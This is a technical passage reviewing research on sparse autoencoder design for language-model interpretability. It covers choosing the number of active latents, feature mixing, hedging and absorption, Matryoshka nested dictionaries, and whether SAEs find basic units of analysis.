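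An SAE can reconstruct its input better while using the wrong latents. *SynthSAEBench* tested this on artificial data with known features, with all SAEs at an L0 of 25. As the overlap between features increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while MP-SAE explained more but its latents matched the true features less well. The paper concludes that the more powerful encoder uses accidental overlap to reduce the error. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder in 2023 partly because of a related worry. MP-SAE's higher explained variance is therefore only weak evidence that it is better for interpretability.

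### Latents that stay active across tokens

All these designs choose a new set of latents for each token, although a topic or a style of writing can last for many tokens. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found signs of this persistence in ordinary SAEs. After a latent fired, the model's later activation vectors kept an unusually large component along its direction. Adding the latents from earlier tokens also improved the reconstruction of later tokens, but not when the earlier latents came from shuffled text.

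Their SAE gives each latent a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

new h = λ × old h + (1 − λ) × a

Here a is the latent's activation on the current token, and each latent learns its own λ between 0 and 0.999. The decoder takes h as input instead of a. Suppose a latent with λ = 0.9 fires at 4.0 on "Canada" and not on the words that follow. Its state h is 0.4 on "Canada", then 0.36 and 0.32 on the next two words, so it still contributes several words later. With λ = 0, the latent behaves as in an ordinary SAE.

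On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, most latents learned a small λ and a few learned a large one. A linear probe trained on the 1% of latents with the largest λ predicted a passage's subject nearly as well as one trained on latents chosen using subject labels. Reconstruction was competitive with that of standard SAEs.

These experiments used BatchTopK with an average budget of 20 latents per token, but the budget applied only to new activations. The decoder also received whatever remained from earlier tokens, so it used more than 20 latents. To check whether this explained the result, Luo and colleagues restricted the decoder to 20 entries per token, and the reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard SAEs. Even so, L0 measured on the new activations understates how many latents a person would have to read to explain a token.

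## Choosing how many latents are active

Nearly every design so far requires choosing L0, either directly as a budget k or indirectly through a penalty coefficient. Researchers have usually treated this choice as a matter of preference, since more active latents make the reconstruction more accurate but the explanation longer. A plot of error against L0 shows this tradeoff. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes two assumptions behind such plots. The first is that the SAE with the lower error at a given L0 is better, and the second is that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

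The post accompanies *Sparse but Wrong*, a 2025 paper by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject both assumptions. They argue that L0 affects which directions the SAE learns, and that setting it too low or too high makes the SAE learn the wrong ones.

### Five features and a budget of 1.8

They tested this on artificial data, where they knew the correct features. The smallest test had five features at right angles to one another. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so an input contained two on average, a number they call the true L0. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were unrelated to one another. The SAEs used BatchTopK, which allows the average number of active latents per input to be a fraction.

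At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features exactly. At an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started training from the correct solution, so any departure from it had to come from training. The latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction, but not of one another's. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents took on a negative amount of the first feature's direction. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

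Negative mixing could be widespread in language, because most specific topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

### Why a wrong dictionary can have a lower error

The table shows how this can happen in the running example by comparing the original directions with a dictionary that replaces d₁ and d₂ with the diagonals (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. BatchTopK divides a fixed total of active latents between "the" and "Canada".

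| Average k | Total squared error, original directions | Total squared error, diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.96 | 12.21 |
| 1.5 | 8.96 | 6.43 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 3.05 |
| 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With k = 1, there are two activations in total, and both go to "Canada". The original dictionary uses them for d₁ and d₂. The first diagonal covers most of d₁ and d₂ with one activation, which leaves the other for d₃. At k = 2 and k = 2.5, the diagonals have a higher error because "the" consists almost entirely of d₁ and needs both diagonals to represent it. At k = 3, the two dictionaries have the same error.

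Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs on data with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. Both SAEs had an L0 of 5. They built one directly from the true features, and its mean squared error was 4.88. They trained the other, and its error was 2.73, or 44% lower, even though every one of its latents was a mixture of features.

They also proved that mixing features lowers the squared error in a simple case. Suppose feature A is present alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature B on another 40%, always with strength 1, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points along A misses B whenever B is present, so its average error over all inputs is 0.40. A latent that points along 0.6A + 0.4B has an error of about 0.31 when A is alone and 0.08 when both are present, so its average error is about 0.15.

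A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It considers the inputs on which latent i fires and feature j is present, but latent j falls outside the budget. Tilting latent i's direction slightly towards feature j changes the average error at the rate

−2 × (share of such inputs) × (average product of the two features' strengths on them)

This is negative if any such inputs exist, so a small tilt lowers the error. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and gradient descent will move away from it.

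However, the theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. Its rate is negative whether or not the features are correlated, so it predicts positive mixing in every case. In the experiments, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and anti-correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper attributes the sign to the correlation, but the strengths in the formula are all positive, so their product can't change sign.

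A likely explanation is that the theorem assumes an SAE without offsets, whereas the trained SAEs had them. The decoder offset b can supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent then reduces the error further only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent fires. An experiment in *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) fits this explanation. They trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features, the second of which was present on 20% of inputs. The latent learned only the first feature, and the offset learned the second with a strength of 0.2.

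### What plots of error against L0 can miss

On the data with 50 features, the trained SAE had a lower error than the correct SAE at every L0 below 11. At an L0 of 1 or 2, its latents were almost unrelated to the true features. A training method that always found the correct dictionary would do worse in this comparison, and a researcher who invented one might discard it.

The criticism applies when L0 is below its true value, which nobody knows for a language model. Many of the comparisons between Gated, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs used an L0 below 100. If the true value is higher, the design with the lowest error may have achieved it partly by mixing features more effectively. Small differences in error are therefore weak evidence of better latents, though this doesn't show that any particular design benefited from mixing.

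Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee correct latents either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs trained on artificial data with 3,200 features, an average of 20 of them active at a time, in 100 dimensions. The SAEs had the right width and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, though TopK recovered nearly all of the features in one version of the data. The features in this test overlapped far more than those in the 50-feature test, which were at right angles to each other.

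### What happens when L0 is too high

An SAE with too many active latents goes wrong for a different reason. Several dictionaries then have almost the same low error, as happens with no sparsity rule and as the two in the table do at k = 3. The blog post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* illustrates this with 20 features and a true L0 of 5. With an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and with 8, most were badly wrong, but they did not systematically absorb the most common feature as they did with an L0 of 4. As L0 fell from 10 to 2 during one training run, the latents for rare features were worse affected while it was too high, and those for common features began to go wrong once it was too low.

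*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a similar decline on a toy network with 32 features, using SAEs with an L1 penalty. Of the features the network represented well, the SAEs recovered 77% at an L0 of 4.4, 27% at 7.9 and 15% at 14.7, while the reconstruction error fell by more than three-quarters. The SAEs had 128 latents, four times as many as the network had features, so excess width may have contributed.

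An SAE also recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually changed L0 to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then held it there for another 5,000. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, but the one that started at 2 still had many wrong ones at the end. They suggest that a low L0 pushes the latents into mixtures that are hard to leave because small changes increase the error, while a high L0 exerts no comparable pressure and leaves the latents free to move. Makhzani and Frey also lowered k during training, but to prevent dead units.

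*l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes another remedy, which adds the reconstruction errors at two budgets:

loss = L(4) + λL(8)

This loss has the same form as OpenAI's Multi-TopK loss, but it worked best with most of the weight on the larger budget. With a true L0 of 5, equal weights left some mixing, while weighting the larger budget 20 times as heavily recovered every feature. The larger budget discourages mixing, and the smaller one rules out many of the other solutions the larger one would allow.

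JumpReLU may need less tuning. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature data with Anthropic's recipe, L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. The running example suggests that L0 stays steady while the threshold moves within a gap between scores. With a direct L0 penalty, the best threshold is √λ, so any λ between 0.16 and 2.25 puts the threshold between 0.4 and 1.5. Neither token has a score in that range, so L0 remains 2.5. The features in the 50-feature data leave a similar gap, because their strengths were close to 1 when present and 0 when absent. A language model's features probably vary much more in strength, so λ may still need tuning there.

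### Measuring the overlap between decoder directions

For language models, whose true features are unknown, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure. If many latents have taken on part of the same feature, their directions should overlap more. The measure, decoder pairwise cosine similarity, is the average overlap across all pairs of latents:

c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

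The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If two latents represent perpendicular features but each also include a third feature with a coefficient of 0.3, their cosine is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near 11 when the researchers fit the features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped.

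c_dec detects mixing only when several latents share the same unwanted feature. It doesn't detect the mixing in the running example, where the diagonals are at right angles to each other and to the remaining directions, so c_dec is 0 for both dictionaries.

To test c_dec on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared c_dec with performance on over 100 sparse probing tasks. In both models, c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near this elbow in the curve. c_dec had a clear minimum for Llama, but for Gemma it was almost flat over a long range above the elbow. The Gemma results therefore ruled out low L0 values without identifying a single best one.

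On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better than BatchTopK at probing, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold. In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, the researchers found signs that the single threshold was too low for some latents and too high for others. Most projections of the activation vectors onto its decoder directions were closer to zero than with an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a separate group was very large.

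Most of the public SAEs with an available L0 had values below 100. Newer releases have similar values. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists target ranges of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 for Google DeepMind's SAEs on a Gemma 3 model. If the estimate of 200 or more applied to these models, even the highest range would be too low.

How reliably c_dec identifies the best L0 remains uncertain, since the experiments cover only a few layers of two small models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend treating it as one signal among several, because it matches probing performance imperfectly, especially at high L0. They consider it most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where researchers may have no labelled concepts for probing. Using c_dec also requires training a series of SAEs. They tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c_dec, which worked well on artificial data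 but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two authors, also tested this on artificial data. Raising L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also on more inputs that did not. Choosing L0 well can reduce these errors, but no design came close to eliminating them at any L0. The best F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on labelled examples averaged 0.97.

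### Too few latents in the dictionary

A latent can also mix features because the dictionary is too narrow, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. When an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated one, it can lower its reconstruction error by adding some of the missing feature to the latent it has.

They demonstrated this with the single-latent SAE. The second feature now occurred on 20% of the inputs that contained the first, and never without it. The latent learned a mixture of the two features, with the second about a quarter as strong as the first. A larger L1 penalty didn't prevent this, because the mixture never made the latent fire on additional inputs. When the second feature could also occur alone, the mixture caused extra activations, and a large enough penalty prevented the mixing.

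To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Train an SAE, then make a copy with 64 extra latents.
2. Continue training both on the same text.
3. Compare the directions of the original latents in the two SAEs, and measure how much of the difference lies along the new latents' directions.
4. Subtract the amount that would lie along 64 random directions.

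When a feature gets its own latent, any old latent that contained part of that feature should lose that part. For example, when researchers added one latent to an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in these and other links.

Hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. L0 mattered far less than width, though very low values increased hedging somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs. This gives little support to the idea that a low L0 is a major cause of mixing in real SAEs, but it doesn't refute the idea. The procedure detects only mixtures that the 64 new latents remove, and a low L0 can mix features that already have latents of their own.

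The best L0 also depends on the width. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present on an input. Even then, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent. An L0 of 200 for 32,768 latents is therefore not a target for dictionaries of other sizes, and wider ones should generally need a higher L0.

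### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, had earlier proposed a way to choose width and L0 together. They treat an SAE as a code for sending activation vectors to someone who already has the decoder. For each active latent, the sender has to state which one it is and how strong it is, so the number of bits is at most about

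L0 × (B + log₂ m)

where m is the width and B is the number of bits for each strength. A public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token if B is 7. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376.

Extreme sparsity also makes the description longer. An SAE could have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens, so that L0 is always 1, but stating which latent is active would then take about 2,000 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which comes from multiplying by the 7 bits for the latent's strength. Its own formula adds those 7 bits, for a total of about 2,006. This is still more than 1,405 bits, so the argument holds, but by a smaller margin.

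To apply the method, a researcher fixes an acceptable error, trains SAEs of different widths and L0 values that all reach it, and picks the one with the shortest description. On MNIST's handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that this SAE had latents for pen strokes. SAEs with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments, and those with a lower L0 had latents that resembled whole digits.

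Minimising description length can favour separate features where minimising the number of active latents (L0) would not. Suppose two independent features are each present on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for their combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19, because one latent replaces two when both features are present. But it raises the number of bits needed to state which latents are active from about 0.94 to 0.95 per input. If the features instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the third latent reduces this number to about 0.69. The shortest description can therefore include a latent for the combination when features are strongly correlated.

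*Sparse but Wrong* argues that this method can't choose L0 for a given width, since SAEs of the same width with different L0 values rarely have the same error. Lee and colleagues' top-AFA rule removes the need to choose L0, but in a *ClasSAE* (2026) comparison it activated about 1,184 latents, while most of the other designs used around 380.

### Rare latents and a larger budget

Raising L0 towards 200 may have a drawback that c_dec and probing don't detect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that increasing k from 32 to 128 made rare latents in GPT-2 small less likely to stay active when the text was paraphrased.

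The two findings could both be correct. Probing selects the latents that best predict a label, so probing results can improve even if many rare latents become less reliable. GPT-2 small may also have a lower correct L0 than the models Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied. In their 20-feature example, the latents for rare features degraded most when k was too high, so 128 active latents might already be too many for GPT-2's rare latents. Measuring c_dec on the SAEs from the paraphrase study would help test this, but neither paper does so.

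Researchers can currently use the evidence to rule out an L0 that is too low more reliably than to identify the right one. They can train SAEs at several L0 values, discard those with an L0 below the elbow in c_dec, and choose among the rest with a test close to the intended use. For a detector of a rare concept, that test should include paraphrases as well as probing accuracy.

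## General and specific features: absorption and the Matryoshka autoencoder

Many concepts are special cases of others. Every comma is a punctuation mark, and every token for the word "short" starts with S. If a language model represents both the general and the specific feature, an SAE with a latent for each must activate both latents on the same token, but sparsity mechanisms favor activating only one.

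### Feature splitting

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that one latent in a narrow SAE could correspond to several more specific latents in a wider one, which they called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, corresponded to three latents in a wider SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Feature splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Both latents are easy to understand, and together they cover the letter.

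However, splitting can leave the dictionary without a latent for the general concept. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The "punctuation mark" direction remains a component of each specific latent's decoder direction, but no latent fires on punctuation in general. If the language model itself uses the general concept, the SAE's latents do not show this.

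### How a latent develops gaps

Splitting can also be partial, so that a general latent survives but stops firing on some of its cases. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features with perpendicular directions p and c, each with strength 1 when present. The token "sand" is then p, and "short" is p + c. Two dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly:

| | Direction of latent 1 | Direction of latent 2 | Active on "sand" | Active on "short" |
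|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | p | c | Latent 1 | Latents 1 and 2 |
| Absorption | p | (p + c)/√2 | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |

The second dictionary needs one active latent on "short" instead of two. An L1 penalty also favours it, because the activations on "short" add up to 1.41 instead of 2. The encoder can easily produce this pattern, since an encoder row of p − c gives latent 1 a score of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short".

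Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed the "starts with S" direction. Absorption differs from feature hedging, which comes from having too few latents, since here the SAE has a latent for each feature.

"A is for Absorption" reproduced absorption with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE learned all four exactly. The data was then changed so that the second feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only with the first, present on 25%. The first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction became a sum of the two features. This lowered the pair's average number of active latents per input from 0.30 to 0.25. The other two features, which were still independent, were unaffected.

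### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words as features with known labels. Their prompts listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activation vectors at the word's token. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, they then found the latent whose encoder row best matched each probe.

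The latents were never as accurate as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, they rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. In SAEs with a high L0, they missed fewer but fired on more words with the wrong letter.

One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, shows how absorption contributes to the missed words. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can output its first letter. Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it supplies a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

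The researchers tested whether the model uses this contribution. Zeroing latent 1085 on "short" reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect.

To measure how common this is, they defined an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter. If adding a latent to the best one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, treat the feature as split and include both, and so on.
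2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's choice of the right letter.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest contribution leads the next by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

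Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token. The researchers chose the cutoffs by inspecting examples, so the rates are better for comparing SAEs than as absolute figures.

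Absorption is a particular problem for anyone using a latent as a detector. A latent for deceptive behaviour might look right on every example a researcher inspects but fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own latent.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divide the latents into groups and require the first group to reconstruct the input by itself, then the first two groups together, and so on. Their main SAE has five nested dictionaries, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Writing x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ for the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

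loss = ‖x − x̂⁽²⁰⁴⁸⁾‖² + ‖x − x̂⁽⁶¹⁴⁴⁾‖² + … + ‖x − x̂⁽⁶⁵⁵³⁶⁾‖²

The loss also includes the AuxK term for dead latents. The encoder and the sparsity rule, BatchTopK, run once per batch. Each partial reconstruction then uses the active latents in its dictionary.

The smallest dictionary has only 2,048 latents, so it works best when they represent general features that apply to many inputs. Specific features tend to end up in later groups. If a general latent in the first group doesn't activate on "short", the smaller dictionaries have no "short" latent to compensate, so their errors rise.

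The running example can show the size of this effect. Suppose d₁ is a general feature present in both tokens, and d₂ a specific one that is strong only in "Canada". An absorbing dictionary replaces d₂ with a direction that combines the two, (5d₁ + 4d₂)/√41. On "Canada", this latent fires at about 6.4 and the d₁ latent is silent. On "the", the d₁ latent still fires at 3.0. The table compares the dictionaries under BatchTopK with an average of two active latents, when the small dictionary contains only the d₁ latent:

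| | Error of the small dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original directions | 24.96 | 2.71 | 27.67 |
| Absorbing directions | 49.96 | 0.46 | 50.42 |

An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is trained only on the full dictionary's error, so it would favour absorption, which frees an active latent to represent d₄ on "Canada". The Matryoshka loss favours the original directions, because under absorption the small dictionary loses the whole contribution of d₁ to "Canada", which adds 5² = 25 to its squared error.

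This protection works only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the specific one, since two latents in the same group are always available together. More groups should therefore reduce absorption, and in the paper's tests ten groups led to slightly less absorption than five. But ten groups also made the reconstructions much less useful to the language model and the latents harder to interpret. Three groups gave results closer to those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

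### What nesting gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues first examined a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both.

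Among SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It needed one latent per first letter on average, while BatchTopK split the same information across three.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance rather than 72%. At higher L0 values, replacing the model's activations with either SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about equally. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Weighting each error by the number of latents its group adds brought the effect on predictions close to BatchTopK's, but increased absorption. Protecting the general latents therefore seems to require some loss of accuracy.

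The benefits have not appeared in every test. On a model trained on chess games, where researchers can derive a list of correct features from the board, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs and slightly worse at high L0. They can also vary more between training runs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random seeds on the image model DINOv2. At an L0 of about 32, the consistency score was 0.67 for Matryoshka SAEs, 0.83 for BatchTopK and 0.90 for TopK. A Matryoshka SAE may therefore have fewer gaps in its general latents but still learn different latents in each run.

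Changing the training text is another possible remedy. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B after disrupting word co-occurrence patterns. Absorption depends on a specific feature always occurring with a general one, so this method addresses its cause.

### Absorption at different budgets

Stępień and colleagues measured absorption in four designs on Gemma 2 2B, each with 16,384 latents:

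| Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | SoftSAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.105 |
| 40 | 0.275 | 0.267 | 0.226 | 0.056 |
| 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.093 | 0.015 |
| 160 | 0.060 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.029 | 0.110 |

Nesting and a larger budget both reduce absorption. At k = 20, nesting reduces the absorption score from BatchTopK's 0.317 to 0.105. Raising BatchTopK's budget from 20 to 80 reduces it almost as much, to 0.116. Doing both reduces it to 0.015. The larger budget also reduces splitting in BatchTopK, from 2.9 latents per first letter at k = 20 to about 1.0 at k = 80.

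The effect of the budget makes sense because absorption requires one fewer active latent, which helps less when more latents can be active. In the running example, the absorbing directions reduce the full dictionary's error by 2.25 at an average k of 2, but by only 0.09 at an average k of 3.

The pattern does not hold at k = 320, where Matryoshka has the highest score of the four. The paper does not explain this or give margins of error, so the result could be a peculiarity of one training run. Still, nesting may not help at every value of k.

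Width also seems to affect absorption, at least without nesting. At k = 40, BatchTopK's absorption score was 0.267 with 16,384 latents in this experiment and 0.49 with 65,536 in Bussmann and colleagues' experiment, while Matryoshka's was about 0.05 in both. The two teams used different training text and may have calculated the score slightly differently, but BatchTopK's higher score at the larger width fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs absorb more.

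### When the general feature replaces the specific ones

Sparsity can also have the opposite effect, preserving the general latent and eliminating the specific ones. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) calculate when this is a net benefit for a parent concept such as "fruit" with children such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child's direction is v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent's direction, rᵢ is the part unique to that child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. The directions v and rᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

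When k children are present, with k now counting active children and not the SAE's budget, the activation vector is kv + α(r₁ + … + rₖ). With a penalty of λ per active latent, there are two simple ways to represent it:

- Child latents only: k active latents and no error, for a cost of λk.
- Parent latent only: one active latent and an error of α²k, for a cost of α²k + λ.

The parent alone is cheaper when

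λ > α²k/(k − 1)

If α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 with two children present and about 0.33 with four. It falls as more children are present because a single parent latent replaces more child latents. With only one child present, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but they mean something different from absorption in the first-letter experiments. In those experiments, the specific latent takes over part of the general latent's role, whereas here the specific latents are missing from the dictionary. An SAE could therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Under an extra assumption about the smallest dictionary, Zhang and colleagues predict that a Matryoshka SAE stops representing the children's distinctive parts once λ exceeds α². In the example, α² is 0.25, which is below both thresholds, so protecting "fruit" might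 make it easier to lose "pear".

In simulations with 30 combinations of family size and α, the formula predicted the transition to within about 5%. This is a weak test, because the simulations only compared the losses of the same two strategies on random samples. Trained TopK SAEs provide a more informative test, and they matched the predicted transition to within one step of the budget in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs learned a mixture of parent and child directions.

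The researchers also tested public SAEs for Pythia-160M on families of words from WordNet, a database of relations between English words. They measured how much more closely the decoder directions matched each family's parent direction than its children's. The theory predicts that this gap is larger for families with a lower threshold. On families set aside for the final test, the correlation between gap and threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Random groups of words did not reproduce this correlation.

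They developed this measure after the test they had originally registered failed. That test was based on which latent fired most strongly on each word, and it gave a correlation of +0.41 when the theory required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to an effect of family size. Using fresh families guards against fitting the new measure to the data, but the evidence comes from one small model and is weaker than if the original test had succeeded.

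### Do SAEs find basic units?

Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a wide enough SAE might find a set of "true features". Splitting and absorption make this doubtful, because the latents change with dictionary width. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) argues that no single width gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

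*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests completeness by moving latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones trained on the same model, either GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 2B. Latents that resembled existing ones usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Others had no close match and usually improved the reconstruction, so the narrower SAEs had missed some features altogether.

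Wider SAEs add these missing features, but they can also combine features that were separate. Suppose each image contains one of three shapes in one of three colours. An SAE with six latents can represent the colours and shapes separately, with two latents active on each image. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active on each image. Training for sparsity favours the second dictionary even if the network treats colour and shape as independent.

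The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent would include this last direction if it had absorbed a first-letter feature.

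Given only descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the "Einstein" direction may also contain something specific to Einstein that the meta-SAE missed. Bussmann and colleagues repeated this measurement on the largest SAEs from another set, and the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance for BatchTopK but 42% for Matryoshka. How much latents combine features therefore depends partly on how the SAE is trained.

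In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the idea that basic units exist. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE with the right active budget recovers the features that are common enough relative to the total frequency of the features that don't fit in its dictionary. A wider SAE should keep these features and add rarer ones.

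They tested this with TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five wider SAEs, with a cosine of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

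The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a wide enough SAE. One example is the latent for words starting with "a" in SAEs on Google's Gemini embedding model. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which it fired:

| Width | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" | Words starting with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
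| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, three specific latents covered most of the missing words, and their directions included part of the general "a" direction. At 131,072 latents, the general and specific latents coexisted with almost no overlap.

The recovery may be due more to a larger k than to greater width. The SAE with 2,048 latents used k = 32, while the one with 131,072 used k = 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs the larger k, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from too small a k, which is consistent with the decline in absorption on Gemma as k rises from 20 to 160.

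The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that SAEs often learn combinations of simpler directions, which the atomic theory attributes to too few latents or too few active ones. The theory also doesn't rule out the "blue square" dictionary, because its proof that the right dictionary is unique requires every set of K features to occur together, and no shape in that example is both red and blue. For general and specific features, a separate theorem guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs, since several sets of directions can produce the same result.

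A match across widths also doesn't prove that a direction is basic, because SAEs of every size could learn the same combination if its parts nearly always occur together. Applying meta-SAEs to the directions that persist would test this more directly. Peng and colleagues also suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, where most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from.

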